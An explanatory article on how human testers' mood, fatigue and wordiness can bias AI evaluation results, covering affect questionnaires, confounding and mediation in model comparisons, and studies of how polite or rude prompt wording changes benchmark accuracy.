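# How the mood, fatigue and wordiness of human testers affect AI evaluation results

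## What is user affect, and by which routes can it reach an evaluation score?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it responds to requests it should refuse. Most evaluations today concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and companies use the results when they decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. Some evaluations run automatically, but many rely on testers, the people who interact with a model in order to evaluate it. Testers may type the messages, decide when to give up, or read and mark the answers, and they may be cheerful, bored, angry or several hours into a shift when they do. Evaluation reports usually include the model's name and the number of testers, but seldom any information about the state the testers were in.

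### Feelings, and what shows of them in text

User affect is the emotional and energetic state of the person using or testing a model. It includes mood, frustration and fatigue, though not everyone would call fatigue a feeling. Psychologists use "affect" as a general term for felt states, including emotions and moods. An emotion is a reaction to something in particular, such as anger at a chatbot's repeated refusals. A mood is weaker, lasts longer and need not be about anything.

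Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988), in *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect*, argued that affect has two dimensions rather than a single scale from bad to good. Positive affect ranges from sadness and lethargy to energy, concentration and enthusiasm, while negative affect ranges from calm to distress, including anger, fear and guilt. In their samples, mostly students, the two measures shared roughly 1 to 5 percent of their variance, so a person's score on one was a poor guide to their score on the other. A tester can therefore be both upset and alert, and may well push a model harder than a contented tester would.

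Fatigue is harder to define and measure. A meta-analysis, *Approaches to inducing mental fatigue*, describes it as lethargy, tiredness and an aversion to continuing the task. The aversion probably matters most for evaluations, since testers often choose how long to work. In *Do All Paths Lead to Mental Fatigue*, an opinion paper from sports science, Holgado, Sanabria and Place (2026) separate the feeling of fatigue from a measurable fall in performance. They point out that long mental work does not always reduce performance, and that when it does, boredom or lack of motivation may explain the fall just as well. In their own experiments, people worked at a computer task until their performance dropped below a threshold they did not know about. Some lasted 9 minutes and some 120, and boredom affected their experience of the task more than fatigue did. Hours on shift and drops in output are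 therefore only rough guides to how tired a tester is.

Tone is the affect that shows in the wording of a message, whether or not the writer feels it. A tired tester may keep writing "please" and "thank you" from habit, and a script can produce angry messages when nobody is angry. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write short emotional sentences and placed them before ordinary test questions. For one part of the study, four graduate students wrote such sentences by hand, covering six emotions for each question. The students were assigned these emotions, so their own mood that day hardly mattered. This kind of experiment can show how a model responds to angry words, but not what angry people type. They may ask a shorter question, leave out a detail, or close the window without sending anything.

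Verbosity is how much a tester writes, regardless of how much relevant information the message contains. A forty-word complaint about a broken program can contain fewer useful facts than an eight-word message that includes the error code. Length is also a poor sign of mood, because some people always write tersely and others are typing on a phone. If short messages get worse answers, an evaluator still has to check whether the cause is their length or missing information.

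### The kinds of evaluation

The simplest kind is the fixed question set, often called a benchmark. Its creators write or collect the questions once and attach an answer key, and anyone can then run any model on the same text. Zhao and colleagues used such sets, including multiple-choice questions from medical exams and school mathematics problems whose answers count only if the number matches the key exactly.

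Real use involves conversation, but hiring people to converse with a model is slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore use simulated users, which are language models instructed to play the human side. The instructions typically include a goal (such as changing a flight), some facts to reveal when the tested model asks for them, and sometimes a personality. If the simulated user acts impatient, it is because the instructions tell it to. After the conversation, the evaluator checks whether the tested model achieved the goal.

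Red-teaming is deliberately probing a model to find harmful or unwanted behaviour. The practice comes from cybersecurity, where a team attacks a system so that its owners can repair it before real attackers do the same. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed tests miss subtle bias because small changes in the input can change the output drastically, whereas a person in a conversation can follow up on whatever the model just wrote. The study's twenty participants were affected by a South Korean stereotype about graduates of regional universities. Each had 45 minutes to get a chatbot to produce that stereotype.

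An uplift trial measures how well people perform with a model's help. Researchers usually assign participants at random to work with or without an AI system, give everyone the same task, such as repairing software or planning a laboratory procedure, and score each participant's work. The difference between the two groups' scores is the estimate of what the model adds.

In human rating, people read a model's outputs and score them, or pick the better of two. These raters may have held the conversations themselves, or they may see only finished text from other people's conversations. Evaluators use human raters when there is no answer key, for instance to judge whether a reply is helpful or harmful.

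### Three routes from tester to score

A tester's state can affect the score through the wording of messages, the tester's conduct, and the judgement of answers. Wording changes the model's input, so the same request phrased differently may get a different answer. Conduct covers what the tester does over a session, such as how much information they supply and how long they persist before stopping, which also changes what the model has to respond to. Judgement comes after the model has finished, when someone scores the answer.

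An invented session shows all three. A shop has hired Ines to find out whether its chatbot will reveal one customer's address to another. She has ten scenarios to get through, it is late afternoon, and her software has crashed twice. That morning she would have opened with a friendly paragraph about a birthday parcel for an aunt. Now she types "need the address on order 4417" and the chatbot refuses. She never tries the friendly version, so nobody learns whether the chatbot would have refused that too.

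Ines tries once more, gets a second refusal and goes on to the next scenario. With more energy, she would have claimed the order as her own and quoted its date, which is on the sheet in front of her. The chatbot might have given way at the sixth message, but she never sends one. In a later scenario, it gives her the street but not the house number. She ticks "no" on the form's question about whether the chatbot broke the rule. A "yes" would have required a written explanation.

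Ines's final tally is one leak in ten scenarios. A manager reading that figure sees a fairly robust chatbot and can't tell how much of that apparent robustness came from Ines's state that afternoon. An angrier tester might have made the same chatbot look worse than it was by attacking out of spite for twenty messages and then marking the street name as a serious leak.

Testers' moods could affect scores in many ways during real sessions. Among the red-teamers whom Kim and colleagues studied, a single attack took from 1 to 26 turns, one participant asked to stop ten minutes early, and the participants themselves rated how harmful the chatbot's answers were. This doesn't prove that mood caused the differences, since people also differ in skill and ideas.

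The routes are not all open in every kind of evaluation:

| Kind of evaluation | Wording | Conduct | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed question set | Yes, frozen by the authors | No | No, where an answer key does the marking |
| Simulated user | Yes, set by instructions | Yes, in imitation | Only if people score the conversations |
| Red-teaming | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people judge the attacks |
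| Uplift trial | Yes, in the group with AI access | Yes, in both groups | Yes, if people grade the work |
| Human rating | Only if raters write the messages | Only if raters hold the conversation | Yes |

A fixed question set has only the wording route, and its authors closed off any variation along it on the day they finished writing. If they wrote in calm examination prose, every model that anyone later runs on the set meets calm examination prose. This makes comparisons between models tidy, since no model drew the grumpy tester. It also means that the score describes performance for users who write like examiners. (Some question sets ask for open-ended answers that people have to grade, and then the graders' judgement comes back in.)

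Simulated users only imitate human behavior. A simulated customer gives up after three failed attempts because it was instructed to, or because the simulating model tends to end conversations at that point, and it does not get tired over a thousand conversations. Researchers can control the simulated user's tone and persistence, but they have to guess how impatient people actually behave.

Affect complicates uplift trials in particular because it can change results on both sides of the comparison, possibly by different amounts. A discouraged participant with AI access may ask the model less and make less use of a good answer. Participants without access can also get discouraged, and their work then suffers with no model involved. A confound is, roughly, an outside factor that falls unevenly on the conditions and distorts the comparison. Whether affect is a confound here depends on where the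 discouragement came from.

### Instruments for measuring affect

Message text is weak evidence of what a tester feels, so researchers generally ask testers directly. Kim and colleagues gave their red-teamers six questionnaires. Three covered self-esteem and stigma, and the other three measured mood (PANAS), distress (SUDS) and workload (NASA-TLX). The last three all predate large language models, and each has gaps that matter when measuring how testers feel.

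Watson and colleagues built the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) to measure positive and negative affect separately. The questionnaire lists ten positive words (attentive, interested, alert, excited, enthusiastic, inspired, proud, determined, strong, active) and ten negative words (distressed, upset, hostile, irritable, scared, afraid, ashamed, guilty, nervous, jittery). Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how much each word applies to them over a period the researcher chooses, from "right now" to "in general". Adding up the ratings for each set of words gives two totals, each between 10 and 50.

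Watson and colleagues kept only words that tracked one of the two dimensions strongly and the other hardly at all. Many everyday words failed this test or were never tested. Harmon-Jones, Bastian and Harmon-Jones (2016), in *The Discrete Emotions Questionnaire*, object that the list lacks "happy", "sad" and "angry". They also cite findings that positive scores can rise while people are angry, presumably because an angry person feels alert, active and determined. A red-teamer angry at a chatbot could therefore end a session with a higher positive score than they started with. The list also lacks "tired", "bored" and "frustrated", so fatigue can appear only indirectly, as low ratings for words like "alert".

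In the scale's original data, respondents who described their feelings "right now" averaged 14.8 on the negative total, close to the minimum of 10, which leaves little room to tell a good day from an ordinary one. When 101 students repeated that rating eight weeks later, the two sets of scores correlated at .54 for positive affect and .45 for negative, so part of what looks like today's mood is the person's usual level. Ratings before and after a session show what changed better than a single rating, which mixes the tester's current mood with their usual level.

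The therapists Joseph Wolpe and Arnold Lazarus introduced the Subjective Units of Distress Scale (SUDS) in 1966. Patients gave a single number for their present anxiety, from 0 for absolute calm to 100 for the worst they had ever felt or could imagine. Answering takes seconds, so a researcher can repeat the question during a session with little interruption. Mattera and Zaboski (2025), in *Rethinking the Subjective Units of Distress Scale*, find the number hard to interpret because a high rating may reflect fear, general overwhelm or frustration, and because researchers vary in whether they ask about current or peak distress. They consider a single-item scale better suited to following one person over time than to comparing people, which seems right because each person defines their own 100. In evaluations, a low rating also doesn't rule out boredom, since a very bored tester can truthfully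 answer 5.

The questions in the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, are more about the work than the person. The US space agency developed the index for aviation, and *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) describes its spread to usability laboratories, hospitals, control rooms and classrooms. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In NASA's manual, the effort question is how hard people had to work to reach their level of performance, and the frustration question is how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt. Each rating runs from 0 to 100. On the performance scale, a high number means a poor performance, which has confused people, according to the manual.

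Respondents then go through all 15 possible pairs of the six scales and choose, in each pair, the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight *w*. With *r* for the rating, the overall score is

workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

The weighting can hide the frustration that an evaluator of testers wants to measure. Suppose two red-teamers rate their frustration at 90. One chose frustration in all five pairs that included it, which adds 5 × 90 / 15 = 30 points to the overall score. The other chose it once, which adds 6. Anyone interested in frustration is better off reading that scale by itself, as many researchers do.

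*NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveys 550 studies and finds other reasons to treat the ratings with care. What people did just before a task can affect how they rate it, and workload may not match performance, because someone may do well but end up exhausted, or find an easy monitoring job draining because it is dull. Hart also complains that researchers alter the scales but keep the name, which makes results hard to compare. Kim and colleagues, for example, had their red-teamers answer from 1 to 10. They also gave the questionnaire only once, after the session, so there is no baseline for measuring change.

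None of the three, in its standard form, includes a question about tiredness. An early version of NASA's index had a fatigue scale, but its developers dropped it as irrelevant to workload. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it is inconvenient for anyone studying long red-teaming shifts. An expanded version of PANAS adds four words for fatigue. *Reduced Environmental Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, a clinical trial that used it, lists them as sleepy, tired, sluggish and drowsy. Measuring boredom would still require a separate question.

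## When is a tester's mood a confound, and when is it noise or part of the effect?

Whether an evaluator should adjust scores for testers' frustration depends on where the frustration came from and what the evaluator wants to know. The evaluator can't decide from each session's frustration rating alone, because the ratings can look identical in evaluations where adjusting is right and in those where it is a mistake.

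### Four roles for the same frustration

Suppose the shop that hired Ines now wants to compare its current chatbot with a possible replacement, and she tests both for leaks of customer data.

If Ines tests the current chatbot in the mornings and the replacement in the late afternoons, when she is tired and gives up sooner, the replacement looks safer than it is. Her tiredness is a confound. *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk*, a medical paper, lists three conditions that a confound meets: it affects the outcome independently, it is related to the exposure (here, which chatbot Ines is testing), and it is not a result of the exposure, so it does not lie on the path from exposure to outcome.

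Random error is variation that doesn't systematically favour either condition. If Ines tosses a coin before each session to choose the chatbot, each chatbot is equally likely to get her bad half-hours. One may still get more of them by luck in a short test, but the imbalance shrinks as she runs more sessions.

A mediator is a factor that the condition changes and that in turn changes the result. For example, the replacement might answer every request with the same long paragraph about privacy, which annoys Ines so much that she stops after two messages and finds fewer leaks. Her annoyance is then part of the reason the replacement scored well.

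An effect modifier makes the difference between conditions larger or smaller. Suppose the current chatbot leaks in two sessions out of ten regardless of the tester's mood, while the replacement leaks in four out of ten to cheerful testers and never to irritable ones. A cheerful team would reject the replacement and an irritable team would buy it, although each team's result would be correct for testers in the same mood.

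*Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* explains that a variable's role depends on which effect the researcher is trying to estimate, so frustration has no fixed role. It can also have two roles at once, for example when frustrated testers are split unevenly between two models and frustration also hurts one model's results more than the other's.

### A six-point gap between equal models

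Suppose two models are equally good at helping people finish a task. With either model, testers finish the task in 50% of the sessions where they are calm and 30% of those where they are frustrated. Testers run 100 sessions with each model, but they are frustrated in 40 of the sessions with model A and 70 of those with model B.

| | Calm sessions | Successes | Frustrated sessions | Successes | Overall |
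| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 40 | 12 | 42% |
| Model B | 30 | 15 | 70 | 21 | 36% |

A appears to be six points better than B. Suppose B's testers were more frustrated only because the office heating failed during the week of B's sessions. Frustration is then a confound, and comparing the models within each mood removes the gap: both score 50% in calm sessions and 30% in frustrated ones. An evaluator who wants one figure per model can calculate both scores for the same mix of moods. If half the sessions are calm and half frustrated, each model scores 40%.

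The size of the false gap is the effect of frustration multiplied by the difference in how common it was:

20 points × (0.70 − 0.40) = 6 points.

If either factor is zero, so is the gap. *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits* derives the same two requirements for yes-or-no outcomes. Confounding disappears if the third variable is unrelated to the condition or has no effect of its own on the outcome. So finding that testers were often frustrated doesn't show that a comparison was biased, and neither does finding that frustration lowers scores. To show bias, the evaluator needs evidence that frustration was related to the condition, that it affected scores, and that the condition didn't cause it.

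Frustration adds little noise to the results if it affects each session independently. If sessions are scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, and 40% succeed overall, the variance of the scores is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If testers are frustrated in half the sessions, and frustration lowers the success rate from 50% to 30%, each rate is 0.1 from the average. Frustration then accounts for 0.1² = 0.01 of the variance, or about 4%. The six-point error arose because frustration was spread unevenly.

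The same numbers could have a different cause. In this case, the heating works and testers arrive equally calm for both models, but B keeps asking for information they have already given. By the middle of the session, 70% of testers using B are frustrated, compared with 40% of those using A. Frustrated testers give up early and fail more often. The six-point difference is now a real effect of using B, and frustration is the mediator through which B produces it.

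Comparing within moods would still give both models 50% in one mood and 30% in the other, so the evaluator would report that the models are equal. That report would be wrong about what happens when people use B. It would come closer to showing how B would do if its users stayed as calm as A's. A developer might want to know that, for instance to find out whether B's answers have got worse or B has only become less polite. A company choosing between the two models for its customers needs to know the full six-point difference.

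The table alone can't show which of the two stories is true. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, makes this point about statistical methods in general, which usually can't distinguish a confound from a mediator because they can't establish the order of events. Choosing between the stories requires knowing how the sessions went. Both may also be partly true. If the heating accounts for 10 of the 30 extra percentage points of frustration and B for the other 20, then two points of the gap are bias and four are part of B's effect.

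### Frustration before and after a session

The time of measurement helps to sort this out. A tester's rating before they have seen the model can't be a result of that model, so the evaluator may adjust for it. VanderWeele recommends adjusting for factors that precede the exposure and cause the exposure, the outcome or both, and frustration on arrival plausibly affects how the session goes. (Not everything that comes earlier qualifies. A factor that causes neither, but merely shares a hidden cause with each, can introduce bias if the evaluator adjusts for it.)

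A mood rating taken after the session reflects both the tester's mood on arrival and the model's effect on it. Adjusting for that rating removes part of the model's effect, and it can also create a difference between models that perform equally well. Suppose half of all testers arrive tired, and tired testers succeed 30% of the time and rested ones 50%, with either model. Model A annoys only the tired testers, model B annoys everybody, and the annoyance comes too late to change any result. An evaluator who compares only the annoyed sessions finds a 30% success rate for A, whose annoyed testers were all tired, and 40% for B, whose annoyed testers were half tired and half rested, so B looks ten points better. Epidemiologists call a variable like this annoyance a collider, because in a causal diagram the arrows from two causes, here fatigue and the model, meet at it.

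Testers have to give their baseline mood rating before they use any of the models being compared. VanderWeele gives the example of a study of exercise and heart disease that records body mass index at the same time as exercise. Body weight may influence how much people exercise, but earlier exercise has also influenced their weight, so a single measurement could be a confound, a mediator or both. An earlier measurement of weight is easier to interpret. The same problem arises when testers try several models in a day. Ines's mood rating before her second session also comes after her first, and if the first chatbot was maddening, it partly caused her irritation. A rating at the start of the day avoids this problem but misses the software crash at noon. A log of crashes would cover that, as long as the chatbots didn't cause them.

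### How moods become uneven

Confounding can happen unintentionally, and the simplest cause is a fixed order. If every tester works through models A, B, C and D in that order, testers are always most tired when they reach D. They are also most practised by then and may have learned which requests work, so even the direction of the error is uncertain.

Deadlines have a similar effect. A company may test its current model over several quiet weeks and its new one in the four days before launch, when the testers are working late and know a bad result would be unwelcome. The new model's score then includes any effect of that pressure on how long testers persist and how they mark.

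Using a different team for each model is worse still, because the teams also differ in manager, hours, skill and mood. The effect of the team then can't be separated from the effect of the model, even by running more sessions with the same teams.

Uplift trials come close to this arrangement when their results are compared across models. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run such trials. One said that trying another model means recruiting a new group of participants. Another said that even the same group would perform differently six months later, because people would be more used to language models. The interviewees worried mainly about skill with AI rather than mood, but a difference between the groups in either can distort the comparison.

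### What psychologists found about experimenters

A fair schedule doesn't solve the problem of testers knowing which model they are testing. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in their own experiments for decades. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, trace early signs of it to Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse did worse when it wore blinders, when the questioner stood further away, and when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was responding to people leaning forward slightly as the tapping began and straightening up at the right number. In 1933 the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig listed the experimenter's warmth or coolness among the things that could distort a study of people.

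*Interpersonal expectations* (Rosenthal, 1993) describes how Robert Rosenthal found the problem in his own doctoral research. His 108 subjects rated how successful people in photographs looked, experienced success, failure or neither, and then rated more photographs. An analysis he hadn't needed to do showed that the groups' ratings differed before the treatment. The future success group averaged −1.52, compared with −0.86 for the neutral group and −1.02 for the failure group. That low start favoured his hypothesis that success would raise the ratings. Rosenthal had known which treatment each person was about to receive, and suspected that he had influenced them "by tone, or manner, or gestures, or general atmosphere".

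He and others then produced the effect on purpose. Rats learned faster for experimenters who believed their animals were bred to be good at mazes, although the rats were assigned at random. Rosenthal and Rubin reviewed 345 studies in *Interpersonal expectancy effects* (1978). According to a volume from the US National Academies, there was much early controversy about such effects, but their existence is no longer in serious doubt.

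Most of this research manipulated experimenters' expectations, not their mood. *Data Desirability, Experimenter Expectancy, and the Results of Psychological Research* (Rosenthal, Kohn and colleagues, 1966) comes closer to mood because it also manipulated what experimenters wanted. Nineteen graduate students asked 60 women to make up sentences, and said "good" whenever a sentence began with "I" or "we". Written instructions led the experimenters to expect that this praise would work or that it wouldn't, and to see success as flattering or embarrassing to themselves. Neither expectation nor desire alone made a reliable difference. The average increase in "I" and "we" was 3.0 for experimenters who both expected and wanted it, and 3.1 for those who did neither. In the two groups whose desire and expectation conflicted, the averages were 0.8 and 1.3.

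So the experimenters didn't simply get the results they expected. The women rated the experimenters without a conflict as more casual, courteous and pleasant, which suggests that people at ease with their task behaved differently and got different results. The evidence is weak because there were only 19 experimenters and, according to the paper, some of the 28 ratings may have differed by chance. But it shows how a tester's state could matter even if the tester has no favourite. A chatbot receives only the tester's text, but a tester who wants the new model to do well may explain the task to it more carefully.

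### A single model's score

Many evaluations report one model's score with no comparison. Mood is then not strictly a confound, because there are no conditions for it to differ between. If testers were frustrated in 40% of the sessions, the 42% in the example correctly describes the sessions tested, but it can mislead as a forecast for other people. If 10% of the model's real users are frustrated, users overall will succeed 48% of the time, and if 70% are, 36% of the time.

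This is a problem of generalisation, or external validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes it from internal validity, which concerns whether the AI system caused the difference between the groups in the study. The paper recommends that each study state the people, tasks and settings to which its findings should apply. For a customer service chatbot, the right mix of moods is roughly that of its customers, and a test with only calm testers would overstate its performance. The right mix is harder to specify for a test of dangerous misuse. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can't recruit the malicious actors they care about and have to use students or professionals, whose motives differ. A bored student who gives up after half an hour may not show what a malicious actor could do with months to work.

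A tester's mood can also matter in comparisons through effect modification. If frustration lowers B's results more than A's, then even in a perfectly balanced trial, the measured gap between them holds only for that trial's mix of moods.

### Testers and questions as samples

Even when testers' moods are representative, the results come from particular people using particular words. The psychologist Herbert Clark gave the classic warning about words in 1973, using a thought experiment from Edmund Coleman that *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter draws some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people, and finds that they spell the nouns significantly better. Another draws different words and finds the reverse. Each result will hold up with new participants as long as the words stay the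 same, but neither generalizes to nouns and verbs as a whole. Both experimenters treated their words as a fixed effect, as if any other words would have given the same result, when the words were a random sample. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

Ball and colleagues demonstrated it on GPT-4 by asking how often "mango" appeared in lists of 15 words. GPT-4 was right 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6% when the list came first, with 500 trials of each. The usual margin of error for the lower figure is about four points. It covers the luck of which lists came up but not the choice of wording, which made a difference of 27 points. (Current models are far better than GPT-4, but the statistical point doesn't depend on the model.)

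The same reasoning applies to testers. Suppose ten testers hold 100 sessions each, and their underlying success rates vary with a standard deviation of ten points because some are more patient or skilled than others. Treating the 1,000 sessions as independent gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. But the chance involved in which ten people were hired adds an error of 10/√10, or about 3.2 points, which more sessions with the same people won't reduce. The true standard error is therefore about 3.5 points. Similarly, the 4% above holds only if mood varies independently between sessions. If mood depends on the tester or the week, its effect averages out only over many testers and many weeks.

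Standard analyses in psychology accounted for the sampling of people but not of materials. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found in simulations that tests accounting for only one of the two can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, proposed mixed models that treat both as random samples, an approach that carries over to testers and test questions. An evaluation with thousands of questions but only four testers can have the opposite problem, in that its results generalise safely to new questions but not to new testers.

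Measuring the effect of mood itself also requires several testers in each mood. Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue that researchers need several instances of any category whose members may differ. Comparing one angry tester with one calm tester can't isolate the effect of mood, because the two will differ in many other ways.

How much testers differ depends on their task. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), three raters independently scored each model's code against set criteria, and the estimated variance between raters was 0.0014, negligible beside the remaining variation. Testers who write their own messages and decide when to stop can differ much more.

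## How much does tone alone change scores on capability tests?

Researchers measure the effect of tone alone by adding a polite, rude or emotional sentence to a test question and comparing how often a model answers each version correctly. Most experiments find average differences of one or two percentage points. A few models score at least ten points lower when the prompt contains extreme flattery or threats. Some of the best-known results are based on too few questions to support them.

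### Early experiments

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced EmotionPrompt. They wrote eleven sentences of encouragement or pressure, such as "This is very important to my career", and added them to the instructions for 45 tasks. They tested six models, from the small Flan-T5 to GPT-4, and reported relative improvements of 8% on a set of fairly simple tasks and 115% on a harder set.

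Both figures depend on picking the best of the eleven sentences separately for each task. On the simple tasks, without worked examples, the models averaged 51.65% with plain instructions, 51.98% across all eleven sentences, and 55.24% with the best sentence for each task. The 8% is the average of the best-sentence gains over four such settings. The 115% is the average of a 17% gain and a 213% gain, and the 213% gain started from a score of 2.39 on a scale where human experts get 100. Picking the best sentence after seeing the scores produces a gain even if the sentences do nothing, because the highest of eleven noisy scores is usually higher than a single noisy score. Someone who chose one sentence in advance could expect to gain about a third of a point, or two points if the prompt also contained worked examples.

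In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, had native speakers rank them, and combined them with thousands of exam questions. The English questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3.5 scored 60.0% at the politest level and 51.9% at the rudest. Llama 2 70B fell from 55.1% to 28.4%, barely above the 25% that guessing would give.

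Most of that loss came at the rudest level, where the prompt called the model a scumbag. Across the other seven levels, GPT-3.5's score varied by less than three points and Llama 2's by about six. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, scored 75.8% at the politest level and 76.5% at the rudest, with its lowest score in between. Llama 2's near-chance result may partly reflect refusals, which Yin and colleagues expected from some models under abuse. A capability test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, even if the model knows the right one.

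### Fifty questions in five tones

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found that GPT-4o answered more accurately as prompts became ruder. They used ChatGPT to generate 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history. They then added opening phrases that ranged from very polite, such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", to very rude, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", and left the neutral versions without one. Average accuracy over ten runs was 80.8% for very polite prompts, 81.4% for polite, 82.2% for neutral, 82.8% for rude and 84.8% for very rude.

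Four points on 50 questions is two questions. How much that proves depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which the paper doesn't give. Suppose very rude wording gained four questions and lost two. Counting a gain as +1, a loss as −1 and no change as 0, the average difference is (4 − 2)/50 = 0.04. The variance of the differences is 6/50 − 0.04² = 0.1184, so the standard error is √(0.1184/50), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval is then

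4 ± 1.96 × 4.87 ≈ −5.5 to +13.5 points.

With these numbers, rudeness could cost five points or add thirteen. If it gained two questions and lost none, the interval would still run from −1.4 to +9.4. The calculation follows the method that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for comparing two conditions on the same questions. (Miller's formula divides by 49 instead of 50 at one step, which moves each end by about a tenth of a point.)

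Dobariya and Kumar nevertheless reported significant differences for eight of the ten pairs of tones. Their t-tests compared the accuracy of complete runs, so each tone contributed ten numbers (one per run) rather than 50 (one per question). GPT-4o's score varied little between runs, from 80% to 82% with very polite wording and from 82% to 86% with very rude wording. Ten runs are plenty to show that GPT-4o did better on these 50 questions when the wording was very rude, but not that it would do so on another 50, which is the problem Clark illustrated with nouns and verbs.

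Miller's analysis shows why repeated runs can't replace more questions. The variance of an average score is

(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of questions and *K* the number of runs. *V* is the variance between questions in the model's underlying success rate, and *W* is the average variance between its answers to the same question. More runs reduce only the *W* part. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Ten runs then cut the variance by 60%, and even an unlimited number would cut it by no more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves all of it. The same holds for a comparison of tones, with *V* as the variation between questions in how much tone matters.

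The 2025 ordering didn't last, either. Dobariya and Kumar put the 50 questions to GPT-4o again in February 2026 and reported the results in a second paper with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone* (2026). This time the model scored 82.2% with very polite wording, 82.6% with very rude wording and 80.4% with neutral wording. Very polite wording had done significantly worse than neutral in 2025 (p = 0.0024) but did significantly better in 2026 (p = 0.023). OpenAI may have changed the model between the two tests. If so, a tone effect measured on one version is a poor guide to the next.

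### Larger question sets

The 2026 paper also used 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject, and added two extreme tones, sycophantic and threatening. One threat began "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The models had to reply with a letter and no explanation. Two months later, in July 2026, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on the same questions and models, but asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. They also wrote new opening phrases, all between 18 and 25 words long. The lowest and highest accuracies across the seven tones, averaged over ten runs, were:

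| Model | Letter only | Spread | Reasoning first | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 79.28% (threatening) to 81.33% (neutral) | 2.1 | 87.84% (neutral) to 89.04% (rude) | 1.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.25% (threatening) to 82.37% (neutral) | 11.1 | 86.18% (polite) to 86.98% (very rude) | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.42% (neutral) to 90.74% (threatening) | 1.3 | 87.65% (rude) to 90.12% (neutral) | 2.5 |
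| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.53% (sycophantic) to 72.98% (polite) | 12.5 | 85.26% (rude) to 88.25% (neutral) | 3.0 |

The two large spreads in the letter-only test are too large for the choice of questions to explain. Flash Lite gave practically identical answers in every run, so Dobariya and Kumar had to compare tones question by question, and flattery lowered its score by a highly significant ten points relative to neutral wording. For GPT-5-nano they again used run totals. But even if threats had changed as many answers as possible, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, the question-level interval for the drop in score would run from about 5.6 to 16.6 points.

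The 1.3-point difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash is less certain, although the paper reports it as significant. If one answer in twenty differed between neutral and threatening wording, the interval over questions would include zero, running from about −0.5 to +3.1 points.

In the July experiment the large spreads shrank to three points or less, and threats no longer lowered GPT-5-nano's scores. The reasoning may have helped the models recover from a bad start, but the opening phrases had changed too, so it is unclear which change made the difference. In the first experiment the neutral questions had no opening phrase, while the flattery and threats ran to several sentences, so some of the apparent effect of tone could have come from the extra text.

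Kumar and Dobariya also looked at why Flash Lite did worse with rude wording than with neutral. With rude wording, it missed 25 questions that it had answered correctly with neutral wording. Its score fell by only 17 questions, so it must have correctly answered eight that it had missed with neutral wording. The formula used above gives an interval of about 1.0 to 4.9 points for the drop. This excludes zero, although comparing the best and worst of seven tones exaggerates the difference.

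In about 20 of the 25 cases, Flash Lite picked a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut in its reasoning. One question asked what angle a cannon on a moving truck should fire at to reach furthest. After the neutral phrase, Flash Lite worked through the truck's motion at length and chose 49°, the right answer. After the rude phrase, it applied the textbook rule for a stationary cannon and chose 45°.

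The rude phrase also told Flash Lite not to "give any extra text", which contradicted the request for step-by-step reasoning, so an evaluator can't tell from this result whether the insult or the instruction lowered the score. The instruction doesn't fully explain the result either, because Flash Lite's replies to rude wording were on average 35% longer than its replies to neutral wording.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, avoided the problem with run totals by calculating their intervals over questions. They gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout 1,446 questions from six subjects, using very polite and very rude phrases from the earlier 2025 study. The models scored lower with very rude wording in 27 of the 36 comparisons that included it and higher in five, but the differences were small. Only four of all 54 single-subject comparisons were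 significant, and two or three would be expected by chance if tone had no effect.

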